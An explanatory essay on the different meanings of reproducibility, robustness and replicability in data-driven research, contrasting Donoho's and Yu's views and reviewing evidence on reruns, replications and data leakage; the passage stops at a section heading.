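# Computational and scientific reproducibility: when to trust data-driven findings and the AI systems that produce them

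## What do the different kinds of reproducibility mean?

In data-driven research, reproducibility is the ability to get a result again, and some kinds are much harder to achieve than others. Computational reproducibility, the narrower kind, means that someone can run the same analysis on the same data and get the same result. Scientific reproducibility means that a finding holds up when other people make different reasonable choices in the analysis or collect new data. Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the two terms in *After Computational Reproducibility* (2024), an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. A result can easily be computationally reproducible without being scientifically reproducible. Researchers in different fields have also used the same few words for both kinds, sometimes with the meanings swapped.

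### One study, four questions

An invented study helps to distinguish the kinds of reproducibility. A researcher asks whether a follow-up phone call from a nurse keeps discharged patients from coming back as emergencies within 30 days. She takes the records of 2,200 patients whom one hospital discharged last year and leaves out 200 because the hospital has no follow-up record for them. Half of the other 2,000 got a call. Of those, 120 (12%) came back, compared with 150 (15%) of the patients who got no call. She reports that calls cut readmissions by three percentage points, and she puts her data and code online.

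A study is computationally reproducible if a colleague can download its files, run the code and get the same result. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls this simply "reproducibility" and treats "computational reproducibility" as a synonym. The National Academies expect output to be identical to the last bit in most cases, but accept small differences caused by hardware, for instance when parallel processors average long lists of numbers. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues classed a rerun as precise if every statistic matched the published one, and approximate if all of them came within 15% (for p-values, within 0.05).

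A matching rerun doesn't prove that the script is right. If hers counts planned return visits as emergencies, the colleague's rerun will repeat the mistake and produce the same three points. The National Academies concede this in a footnote, and add that the real reason to share code is that other people can read it and find the error. They give the example of an economist who, while trying to reproduce earlier results, exposed faults in a statistics program that many researchers in the field relied on.

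Suppose a second analyst uses the same data but changes one of the first analyst's choices. He reasons that a patient who had come back as an emergency would appear in the hospital's records, so he counts the 200 missing patients as people who stayed well. If 50 of them had received a call and 150 had not, the rates become 11.4% and 13.0%, and the gap shrinks to 1.6 points. Both analysts made reasonable choices. Robustness is agreement between a finding and other reasonable analyses of the same data. Whether this finding is robust depends on how much agreement one requires, because the direction stayed the same but the effect is about half the size.

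Replicability is agreement between a finding and a test of the same question on new data. The data could come from another hospital or from the same hospital a year later. Chance alone moves a gap like this one by a point or two, so the National Academies require only that results be consistent given the uncertainty in the system under study. If the new data come from a different setting or population, such as a children's ward, they use the term generalizability. Replicability does not always come after computational reproducibility. Some large economic databases grow constantly, so the same query returns different records a month later. The National Academies point out that nobody can reproduce the original computation in such cases, though a replication remains possible.

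People want to know whether the claim is true, but it can be reproducible in all these ways and still be false. Suppose that nurses mostly reached patients who were at home and well enough to answer the phone. Those patients would have come back less often even if the call did nothing. Every rerun would still give three points, most reanalyses would show some gap, and any hospital whose nurses worked the same way would find one too. The National Academies compare this to arrows that sit close together on a target but far from the bull's eye. Someone who cannot see the bull's eye should not assume that a tight cluster is an accurate one. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center for Open Science, a research nonprofit, likewise writes that "credible" and "trustworthy" mean that a finding is worth taking seriously, not that it is true.

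### Two histories

The idea of computational reproducibility goes back to Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist who worked in seismic data processing. In 1992 he and Martin Karrenbach proposed merging research papers with the computations behind them and licensing the software so that others could reuse it. Three years later Jonathan Buckheit and David Donoho paraphrased his view in words that people still repeat. They wrote that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship". According to the National Academies' account of the passage, the scholarship itself is the whole software environment together with the instructions that generated the figures.

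Two decades later, the worry about new data became acute in the drug industry. In 2011, Florian Prinz and colleagues reviewed 67 projects at Bayer, most of them on cancer and the rest on women's health and heart disease, and found that published data matched the company's own results in only about 20 to 25% of them. In 2012, Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that Amgen had confirmed 11% of the landmark cancer studies it tried to reproduce. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, name these two reports as the motive for PCS, Yu's framework for trustworthy data analysis, whose initials stand for predictability, computability and stability. Because the companies were repeating laboratory experiments, Claerbout's remedy of documenting the computation would have done little to help them get the same results.

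### Why the terms conflict

The National Academies list the Bayer figure in a table of "reproducibility-related" studies, although by their own definitions it concerns replicability. Slips like this are common. In *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, Barba (2018) found different groups using the terms "in utter contradiction with each other". Her survey, which the National Academies summarise, found that some fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" interchangeably. Many others use "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and "replicability" for work with new data, while a third group reverses these two meanings.

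Computer science has used the terms both ways. The Association for Computing Machinery, its main professional society, introduced badges for articles in 2016 and used "replicability" for results obtained with the authors' own files, but it has since swapped that term with "reproducibility". *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) builds on the society's guidelines and defines reproducibility as a different team getting the results with the original code and data. It also reviews 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and groups them into eight subjects. The most common subject, with about a fifth of the papers, was how to decide which of several models is better, which is quite different from getting a result again.

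Three recent sets of definitions show why the choice of words matters. The first comes from the National Academies. The second comes from SCORE, a programme with US defence funding in which 865 researchers tested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) presents the programme's results. The Norwegian computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen gives the third in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD.

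| What the checkers do | National Academies | SCORE, as the Center for Open Science explains it | Gundersen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same analysis on the same data | reproducibility | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| Analyse the same data in another reasonable way | no term | robustness | reproducibility |
| Test the same question on new data | replicability | replicability | reproducibility |
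| Any of these | no term | repeatability | reproducibility |

The gap in the National Academies' column matters most. Their "reproducibility" requires the same conditions of analysis and their "replicability" requires new data, so neither term covers the analyst who treated the 200 missing patients differently. SCORE has a term for what he did. The programme also had a practical reason to keep its terms separate, because its teams found that a claim's result on one kind of check did little to predict its result on another. SCORE's umbrella term, "repeatability", is a weaker choice because it already has other meanings. Measurement specialists use it for the closeness of readings that one operator takes with one instrument in quick succession, and Raff and colleagues use it for authors rerunning their own code.

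Gundersen calls a study reproducible if outsiders can reach its conclusions using whatever its authors shared, whether a written report, code or data. Because this definition is broad, he adds two sets of qualifiers. One set describes what the checkers had to work with. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues distinguish checks that use the written article alone, the article and code, the article and data, or all three.

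Gundersen's other set describes how close the results came, which he illustrates with a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If the new run puts every test picture in the same class as before, the experiment is outcome reproducible. If a few pictures change class but the original statistical test still shows that one algorithm beats another, it is analysis reproducible. If the checkers use a different test and reach the same conclusion, it is inferentially reproducible. He considers this last kind the most general and is rather dismissive of exact reruns, which he thinks show only that a result carries over to another computer.

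This scheme is useful because it requires people to state what they changed. Its weakness is that it relies on "the same conclusion". Both analysts of the phone calls could write that calls reduce readmissions, and the finding would then count as confirmed. But a hospital manager deciding whether to pay for the nurses would want to know that the effect might be half as large.

Yu's computational reproducibility corresponds to the table's top row and to what the National Academies and SCORE call reproducibility. Her scientific reproducibility covers the next two rows, robustness and replicability. Yu (2024) emphasizes the choices people make during an analysis, saying in a lecture that conclusions from data must capture reality and be stable to human judgment calls at every step. Gundersen would treat a rerun and a new experiment as weaker and stronger forms of reproducibility, but Yu puts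 a successful rerun in a separate category because it keeps all of the original analyst's choices.

### Where the choices come in

Those choices start long before anyone fits a model. Yu calls the full sequence of steps the data science life cycle, and Rewolinski and Yu divide it into six stages. First, the analyst turns a practical problem into a question that data can answer, and collects or finds the data. Next, the analyst cleans the data and explores it with plots and summaries. The third stage, which many projects skip, is a search for natural groupings in the data. In the last three stages, the analyst builds models that predict an outcome, examines the results critically, and reports them to the people who will use them. In practice, analysts return to earlier stages, for example to clean the data again after a plot reveals impossible values.

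A judgment call is a choice in this process that competent people could reasonably make differently. Rewolinski and Yu use the records of more than 43,000 children who came to emergency departments with head injuries as their example, and analyzing them involves many such choices. The code 92 means "not applicable", so a 92 under "injury to the neck" is correct for a child with no injury above the collarbone. A blank there probably means someone in a hurry forgot to fill it in. For some children, the total on a standard coma scale does not equal the sum of its three parts. An analyst can drop the child's record, trust the total, or trust the parts.

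Rewolinski and Yu compared what 19 of their graduate students did with these records. All the students had the same documentation and advice from a paediatric emergency doctor. Some excluded nearly a third of the patients, and some kept fewer than a fifth of the recorded variables. Experienced analysts might have differed less than these students did on a class project. Still, each of the 19 resulting datasets could have gone online with its code and been reproducible in the computational sense.

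Held-out data is a portion of the dataset that the analyst sets aside before fitting a model and uses only afterwards, to see how well the model predicts. Without it, a model that had memorised its examples would look excellent. With the phone-call records, an analyst might fit a model on 1,400 patients to predict who comes back, then test it on the remaining 600. This test is less demanding than replication, because the 600 patients come from the same hospital and their records went through the same cleaning.

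The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which patients happened to be in the sample. A different 2,000 patients would have given a somewhat different gap, but the researcher has no second hospital to study, so she simulates new samples from her own data. The computer picks a patient's record at random from her 2,000, copies it, and returns it before picking again, until it has a new list of 2,000 in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all. She calculates the gap for that list, then repeats the whole procedure a thousand times. In her study, about 95% of the gaps would lie between zero and six points, so the original estimate of three is rough. Because every list is drawn from the patients she kept, the bootstrap doesn't test her decision to exclude the other 200.

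## Why did Bin Yu say that shared data and code are not enough?

Yu wrote *After Computational Reproducibility* in reply to another statistician, David Donoho of Stanford University, who in 1995 had helped set out Claerbout's case for sharing code. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), Donoho went much further, arguing that machine learning has advanced so quickly because its researchers can rerun and improve one another's work within minutes. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published his article in April 2024 with 16 discussions, and Yu's is dated that May. Donoho also thinks that shared data and code are not enough, but he would add a contest with a score, while Yu would add evidence that a result holds up when the analyst's choices change.

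### Donoho's three ingredients

Donoho's first ingredient is data that anyone can download, and his second is code that anyone can rerun exactly. The third is a public contest, which he calls a challenge. The organisers publish a dataset and a numerical measure of success, and competitors try to overtake each other on a leaderboard. In the ImageNet challenge, for example, programs labelled photographs, and a win in 2012 brought deep learning to prominence. A field has what Donoho calls frictionless reproducibility when people can get all of this immediately, without asking permission, with a single line of code.

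Older computational research was often reproducible only in principle. Authors shared some of their data and code and described other details only in the paper. Anyone who tried to repeat the work ran into undocumented steps and decisions. Donoho recalls that experienced researchers became sceptical of nearly everybody else's results.

He argues that a field without all three ingredients gets stuck. Clinical researchers often can't release patient records, so outsiders have no common dataset on which to compare methods. Netflix ran a million-dollar contest on shared data, but few teams shared their code, so others couldn't build on their work. Most often, a field shares data and code but has no contest, as in the invented study of nurses' phone calls. A colleague can rerun that study in a minute but, with no score to beat, has little reason to spend a month improving it.

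In September 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US Senate committee that sharing code and data had been crucial to recent advances in AI. Donoho praises him for saying so and "quibbles" only over whether sharing is sufficient. He decided, "against my inclinations", that contests are essential too. A contest reduces a research contribution to one number, which other people can reproduce and then try to beat. They copy a leading entry, change something, submit the new version and start again. Many of the changes are small, such as making a model wider, and software can search through such variations automatically.

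### Is sharing the reason for the speed?

Donoho's evidence is mostly historical. From the mid-1980s, contests with US defence funding drove large gains in recognising speech, faces and fingerprints, well before deep learning. He concludes that another method could have won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and then improved as much as deep learning did.

This history doesn't separate the effect of sharing from the effects of money and computing power. Donoho estimates that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the first smartphones. In a footnote, he describes the billions of dollars that went into deep learning and says that other methods would also have improved with that much investment. To isolate the effect of sharing, he would need to compare two fields with similar budgets but different sharing habits, and he doesn't have such a pair.

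Donoho's best scientific example also poses a problem for his argument. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their sequences. Donoho says that CASP has followed all three practices rigorously and that its results improved gradually. The results then jumped when machine learning researchers joined, including a DeepMind team with what he calls "overwhelming computational resources". The contest helped DeepMind a lot by providing a target and a fair test, but two decades of following the three practices had not been enough to produce the jump.

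Donoho also predicted that the strategy of training ever larger models, which he calls "brutal scaling", would be limited by its costs, and that open research would narrow the gap with the private laboratories. Three years later, the strongest models still come from companies that keep much of their data and code to themselves. Their lead doesn't refute him, because they built on a decade of open work, but it suggests that a laboratory with enough money can keep making rapid progress after it stops sharing.

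His more modest claim is hard to dispute. People get better at a task when many of them can see the best current attempt, run it and measure whether they have beaten it.

### What a rerun can establish

Donoho thinks that frictionless research also changes what a paper asserts. Researchers report only how well a specific workflow performs on a specific public dataset, by a specific measure, using public code. He calls this "epistemic modesty" and admits that it leaves them with very little to discuss, but he writes that the literature becomes "a transcript of actual code executions, and so is, simply, true".

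If the researcher with the phone-call data wrote up her study this way, she would report that a certain script, run on a certain file of 2,000 records, returns a difference of three percentage points. That would be true even if the script had a mistake in it. But a hospital manager wants to know how many of the patients who got a call would have come back without one. That question is hypothetical, and Donoho is pleased that the new style spares researchers such hypotheticals, which he says younger data scientists find a turn-off.

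A contest also can't easily score this question. The organisers of a photograph contest know what each picture shows, but nobody knows what would have happened to a particular patient if the nurse hadn't phoned. The hospital could estimate the average effect by assigning calls at random, but then it would be collecting new data, and sharing the old code would contribute little. Keyon Vafa's discussion of Donoho's article is titled *Is Causal Inference Compatible With Frictionless Reproducibility?*, according to the list in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) by Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who also discussed the article.

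One way around the problem is to use simulated patients. Donoho describes a contest that Stephen Ruberg and colleagues ran with support from the drug company Eli Lilly, in which more than 100 competitors looked for subgroups among such patients for a $30,000 prize. The organisers had written the simulation, so they knew which subgroups existed. This is a good test of whether a method can recover a known truth. Whether the method would also do so in a real clinical trial depends on how closely the simulation resembles one, and somebody has to judge that without contest scores to go by.

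### What Yu adds

The "after" in Yu's title, *After Computational Reproducibility: Scientific Reproducibility and Trustworthy AI*, fits her view that researchers should achieve a successful rerun and then go beyond it. Her reasons predate the exchange with Donoho.

Yu's reasons go back to her 2013 paper *Stability*. The central idea, as she writes on her slides, is that "at a minimum, reproducibility manifests itself in" stability, meaning that a result should survive reasonable changes to the data and the model. If a finding disappears when a colleague cleans the same hospital records slightly differently, there is little reason to expect it in another hospital's records, which will differ in many ways.

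In January 2024, a few months before her reply to Donoho, Yu credited the stability principle to statistics, control theory and numerical analysis. An engineer who designs an autopilot has to know whether a small gust will cause a small correction or a violent one, and a numerical analyst has to know whether small rounding errors will change a result a little or a lot. Yu applies the same test to a whole data analysis, and she counts the decisions of the person doing it among the disturbances.

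Yu and Kumbier (2020), in *Veridical data science* ("veridical" means truthful), added stability to predictability and computability to make the PCS framework. They present it as a way to build two old scientific principles, prediction and replication, into decisions based on data. They call predictability a reality check, because a model that can't predict new data deserves little trust as an account of the world. Computability covers the part of research that Donoho writes about, and also data storage, the design of algorithms and, on Yu's slides from February 2020, simulations. The framework also specifies that analysts should document their work in notebook files that combine text, code and results, so anyone who follows PCS properly has to show the code.

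Yu and Donoho differ most clearly in how they treat an analyst's decisions. For Donoho, an undisclosed decision is a source of friction because other people have to guess at it to repeat the analysis, and recording it in a script solves the problem. Yu would say that the script records only one of several reasonable choices, and that the analyst still doesn't know how the others would have changed the result. In the phone-call study, a careful reader of the code might notice the line that drops 200 patients, but someone would have to put them back and count again to learn how much that line matters.

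Most standard measures of uncertainty, including the bootstrap, cover only the variation that comes from sampling. In her summary of the framework in *Veridical Data Science*, Yu also includes uncertainty from data cleaning, the choice of algorithm and other judgment calls. Rewolinski and Yu call such choices a key reason why many data-driven findings are difficult or impossible to replicate. These include findings from AI, which is the link to the "trustworthy AI" in Yu's title. Before anyone relies on an AI system's finding from data, she wants the system's developers to account for all these sources of uncertainty and check the finding against reality.

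Others had made a similar distinction before. In a lecture at Stanford, Stodden (2017), who also wrote one of the 16 discussions, treated "statistical" and "computational" reproducibility as separate subjects. Under "statistical", she listed what the journal *Science* began to ask of authors in 2014, including a plan for handling outliers, an estimate of the sample size needed, and a statement of whether the experimenters were blind to the conduct of the experiment. Rules like these fix an analyst's choices in advance, so that she can't pick the ones that favor her hypothesis. They don't show whether an equally sensible plan would have led to a different conclusion, which is what Yu wants to find out. A year before the exchange, *Reinforcing Reproducibility and Replicability* (2023), the introduction to a set of articles on the subject in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, also warned that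 shared files "may be reproducible, but wrong".

### What the other discussants thought

Some replies to Donoho concern how much friction remains. Lorena Barba, whose survey found that the field uses its terms in contradictory ways, titled hers *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction*. Figures from psychology support that title. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which urges its field to follow Donoho's advice, cites an analysis in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows reproduced.

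Gelman doubts that computer science is as frictionless as Donoho makes it sound. In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), Gelman reports that colleagues in the field complain of prominent conference papers that nobody can reproduce. He blames incentives. A professor with many students, each of whom needs several breakthroughs a year, can't make progress at that rate, but can easily appear to by tuning an algorithm to the problem at hand and leaving out the details. Gelman says that enforcing reproducibility would help but wouldn't guarantee quality, because researchers can be entirely open and honest and still produce results that fail to replicate.

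Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, is much closer to Donoho's view. He contributed *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* to the discussion and went further the next year in *Metascience of Pull Requests* (Recht, 2025). There he calls frictionless reproducibility the main driver of progress in machine learning and says that classical statistics has mostly given the field bad advice. The only requirement he would impose on researchers is more openness about code, data and models. He also endorses a blog commenter's view that nobody needs 90 pages of robustness checks when they can try the code and decide for themselves.

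This is probably the most direct challenge to Yu among the replies to Donoho, and it is a good one for tools. Someone who runs a new image classifier on her own photographs is testing it on new data, for a purpose she cares about, and she will soon find out if it is useless. But the argument doesn't carry over to findings. If the hospital manager runs the code from the phone-call study, he gets the same three percentage points as everyone else. Recht and Yu do agree that sampling error is only part of the problem. Recht thinks systematic errors matter more, and Yu widened her definition of uncertainty to cover more than sampling error.

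People don't always check even the tools they use. When Donoho first met with a biologist he worked with, the biologist wondered whether to trust Seurat, a software package for analysing the activity of genes in single cells. A few meetings later, the message was that no one would take the team seriously unless it used Seurat. Donoho looked into the package and its competitors and decided that it had spread because it was easy to use and drew attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". He uses the story to show how quickly good tools can now spread, but a bad tool with attractive plots would spread just as well.

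A data scientist working in industry made that objection in a comment on Gelman's blog post *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023). He saw "a lot of frictionless" around him and "virtually no reproducibility". One of his examples was a very popular forecasting package that, he said, does badly in every comparison of accuracy. Donoho welcomed the comment and replied that reproducibility leads to steady improvement where a field has a defined task and a contest, but not where people only share data and code. The forecasting package is therefore a case for more contests, since a public score would reveal its poor accuracy. This works for forecasts because they can eventually be checked against what happened.

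Donoho answered the 16 discussants in July 2024, in *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"*. That month, a reader commented on Gelman's blog that the rejoinder emphasised the social and community side of data science. The reader agreed with most of Donoho's case but found it naive about obstacles such as privacy rules that protect medical and educational records, and companies that keep code secret when that is more profitable than sharing it.

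### Two goals and one disagreement

Donoho and Yu are mostly describing different goals. Donoho wants faster progress on tasks that a community has agreed to score, while Yu wants analyses that people can act on. Yu's slides for a June 2024 talk, *Bridging the Gap*, describe data science as combining data with knowledge of a subject to make decisions and generate new knowledge. Statisticians have long been divided in this way. Leo Breiman, also at Berkeley, wrote in 2001 that the profession had two cultures, one that modelled how data were generated and one that judged algorithms by how well they predicted. Yu presents PCS as a bridge between the two cultures.

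The same reader of Gelman's blog gave an example of how much these goals can differ. He used to enjoy the contests on the website Kaggle, but lost interest as more of them hid what the data meant, with columns labelled Var1 to Var400. Competitors can still climb the leaderboard with such data, but they can't make the judgment calls that Yu cares about, such as how to treat a blank, because those depend on knowing what the column records.

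They do disagree about how far Donoho's model should spread. Donoho recommends it to medicine and to science in general. He predicts that funding agencies will favour the fields that adopt it and that the others may come to look like "backwaters", and he endorses the view that projects without all three ingredients fall short as empirical science. Gelman found it hard to believe that Donoho meant this, since all three are fairly new and presumably some empirical science came before them. There is also a practical danger that funders who followed the leaderboards would have a reason to prefer studies that predict which patients will return over studies of whether a nurse's call keeps them at home, because anyone can score the predictions against the records. Yu has the better case on this point, because the hospital can't use a high prediction score to decide whether to pay for the calls.

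Still, Donoho's programme would make Yu's checks much easier to run. Donoho expects software that can take a published workflow, replace one algorithm with another wherever it occurs, and recompute every table. He also imagines pointing at a single published number and having the computer bootstrap it. Yu could use such tools to see how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. But they can vary only the steps that researchers have shared. If the researcher in the phone-call study posts her cleaned file of 2,000 patients and not the original 2,200 records, no software can recover the other 200.

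## What does a successful rerun show?

A successful rerun shows that a published number came from the shared data and code, but not that the number is right. Most published work falls well short of Donoho's ideal of a rerun with a single line of code, and often nobody outside the original team can rerun the analysis at all.

### What a rerun needs

To repeat the phone-call analysis exactly, a colleague needs the researcher's data and code, the same software versions, the starting number for any random steps, and a computer that can do the job, any of which can be missing.

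Missing data stops many reruns early. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun 19 Jupyter notebooks, which are files that combine code, its output and explanatory text. Only two ran to the end and produced the expected results. Fifteen failed, 11 of them because they needed data files that were neither in the shared folder nor linked in the article. The checkers couldn't decide about the other two. In one case, the needed file was probably in a very large dataset, but they couldn't find it within an hour.

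Code can depend on something that exists only on the author's computer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists such failures in shared social science projects. One script tried to save its results in a folder that didn't exist on the new machine. Another used functions from an add-on package without loading it first, so the script would run only for someone who had already loaded the package by hand.

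Software also changes after publication. One script in the same list stopped because pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables, had removed a function for adding rows. The colleague can at least see from the error message that something is wrong. If an update changes how a function behaves without removing it, the script may finish and give a different number. Other projects needed Stata, a commercial statistics program that the test machine didn't have. *Reproducible Research in Network Modeling* (2026) calls proprietary software "absolutely unacceptable" in academic research, which seems too strict, since a colleague with a licence can still run the code.

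The usual remedy for software changes is a container, which packages code with the libraries it needs. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) automatically built containers for 443 notebooks from biomedical articles. This fixed two thirds of the earlier failures that involved missing or incompatible libraries, but 54% of the notebooks still matched their original output poorly. Many of these crashed for other reasons or included random steps. Samuel and colleagues also had to infer some libraries from the names each notebook imported, and they ran everything in Python 3.10, although some notebooks dated from Python 2.7. Containers that authors make while their code still works should do better than these reconstructions.

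Many data analyses include random steps. In the phone-call study, the computer might randomly choose which 600 patients to hold out, and it also draws the bootstrap samples randomly. It makes these choices with a fixed calculation that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed leads to the same choices. If the researcher didn't record her seed, a colleague will hold out a different 600 patients and get a slightly different score.

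A recorded seed solves this problem, but it can also preserve a lucky result. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of trying ten seeds and reporting the best, as part of experiments on 2,047 datasets. Roth scored the models by AUC, which is about 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that ranks every positive case above every negative one. Picking the best seed raised the AUC by 0.045 on average and raised it on 92% of the datasets. The effect vanished at about 5,000 records, but half of the datasets had fewer than 2,000. Anyone who reruns such an analysis with the published seed will get the same inflated score.

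Hardware matters less often. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) describes a test of shared methods from computational social science under three conditions. The success rate was 72% in the least prepared condition and 90% in the most prepared, which gave people a ready-made online environment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even in the ready-made environment, one method crashed because it needed more memory than the server had. Hardware can also change the last digits of a result, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Processors that split up a long sum may add the numbers in a different order each time. Language models are even harder to rerun exactly, because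 their answers can vary from run to run.

Spending more time doesn't always overcome these obstacles. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* cites a computational physics project whose members spent up to 40 hours on each of seven articles and reproduced each one only in part. It also cites a check of 24 papers by the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*. The code for only four ran easily without error, and 58% of the papers gave results that differed from the published ones.

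### How often do reruns succeed?

In SCORE's reproduction study, which covers many more fields, Miske and colleagues examined 600 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for only 24% of them, according to the Center for Open Science. The teams then tested 143 papers, rebuilding the dataset themselves for some. Their success depended heavily on what the original authors had shared.

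| Papers tested | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| All 143 | 74% | 54% |
| Authors shared both data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Team rebuilt the dataset from public sources | 38% | 11% |

To rebuild a dataset, a team might download census records and prepare them by following the article's description. The 11% in the bottom row shows how much those descriptions leave out.

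The table doesn't prove that sharing causes success. Authors who expect to share their files may check them more carefully, or careful authors may be more willing to share. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a press release about the study, calls for more research on cause and effect. It also says that the proportion of sampled journals requiring authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. If the requirement helps, a study of newer papers should find higher success rates.

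There is some evidence that requiring authors to share their data and code makes results easier to reproduce. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 papers from journals that require this, most of which also employ an editor to check the files, and reproduced the results of 85%. The team was more lenient than some checkers, since it repaired file paths and installed missing packages without counting these as failures. It also warns that 85% may be an optimistic upper limit, because the sample came from leading journals and favoured papers with public data. Earlier studies in economics had found much lower rates, and Brodeur and colleagues think the journals' policies may partly explain the difference.

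Most of these reruns began partway through the analysis. Nearly all the papers came with cleaned data, but only about 30% also came with the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, a successful rerun confirms the calculations made after cleaning but doesn't test whether the cleaning was correct.

A failed rerun leaves readers without a way to check the reported number, but it doesn't show that the finding is false. The description of the analysis may be incomplete, or the person doing the rerun may have made a mistake.

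### How often do findings replicate?

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data for SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Some teams repeated the original study with new participants, and others analyzed existing data that the original study hadn't used, such as a different survey. A replication succeeded if its result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. By this measure, 49% of the papers replicated. About 40% showed no significant effect, and the remaining 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

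The effects were also much smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so the typical effect fell from about 6% of the variation to 1%.

Small samples can't explain most of the failed replications. If the original effects had been real and as large as reported, the typical replication would have had a more than 99% chance of detecting them. But some shrinkage in the effects was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results. A study is more likely to reach statistical significance when chance has exaggerated its effect, and chance usually doesn't exaggerate the effect as much in a second study.

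The 49% also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and the rates ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which is hardly an independent test because every original result was positive. Some of the lowest came from definitions under which a replication failed if its effect was much smaller or much larger than the original. The hospital manager in the phone-call example would need a definition that accounts for the size of the effect.

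People can also disagree about whether a new study tests the same claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. If the new result differs, the original researchers can reasonably argue that the team chose the wrong stimulus.

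The 74% reproduction rate and the 49% replication rate come from different sets of papers, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of findings that reproduce but fail to replicate. (SCORE's robustness study used another set of 100 papers.) A rerun needed data, which papers in economics and political science were more likely to provide. A replication needed a team with the time and money for a new study, and psychology made up 35% of the papers tested for replication, compared with 24% of those SCORE sampled. The standards were also different, since a replication could succeed with an effect less than half the original size, while a rerun had to come within 15% of the original.

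Even if the same 100 papers had gone through both tests, the subtraction would give only the minimum number that reproduced without replicating. Suppose 74 reproduced and 49 replicated. If all 49 were among the 74, then 25 papers reproduced without replicating. But if all 26 papers that failed to reproduce had replicated, only 23 would have passed both tests, and 51 would have reproduced without replicating. The true number could be anywhere from 25 to 51, and the weak relation SCORE found between its measures gives no reason to assume it is near 25.

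### Why a rerun repeats mistakes

If code contains an error, rerunning it on the same data produces the same wrong number. A study of 110 papers in economics and political science shows that this happens in practice. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier version of that study, reports that more than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but about 25% of the papers had coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as broken file paths. Those figures add up to about 110%, so at least roughly a tenth of the papers must have had an error and still reproduced.

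Data leakage is an error of this kind and is especially common in machine learning. Information from the test data reaches the model during training, so the test no longer shows how well the model would do on new cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the term more broadly, for any misleading link between the predictors and the outcome that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Another trained and tested a model on different tissue samples from the same patients. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosis in a clinic would be.

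By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had found 22 papers reporting leakage, which affected 294 studies in 17 fields. The latest update to their list, in May 2024, raised the totals to 41 papers, 648 studies and 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Because they looked for papers that had already reported errors, their total can't show what share of all studies is affected. The share varies widely between individual reviews. One in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in medicine found them in 3 of 15. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan guess that the true total is vastly higher. Most reviewers read only the articles, so they would have missed errors visible only in the code.

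An invented example shows why a rerun can't detect leakage. A team trains a model to predict which patients will return to hospital as emergencies. Many records appear twice, because two computer systems each saved a copy. The team splits the records at random and doesn't notice that 400 of its 1,000 test cases are copies of training cases. The model has memorised its training cases, so it gets all 400 right. It gets 70% of the other 600 right, which is 420. The reported accuracy is therefore 820 out of 1,000:

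0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%

Everyone who reruns the code gets 82%, but about 40% of the test cases are copies of records in the training data. New patients have no copies there, so the model will be right only about 70% of the time for them. Bootstrapping wouldn't reveal the problem, because resampling the 1,000 test cases would again give about 40% copies and usually a score between 80% and 84%. If somebody noticed the duplicates, the team could avoid the problem by deleting them before splitting the records into training and test sets.

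### How much does leakage matter?

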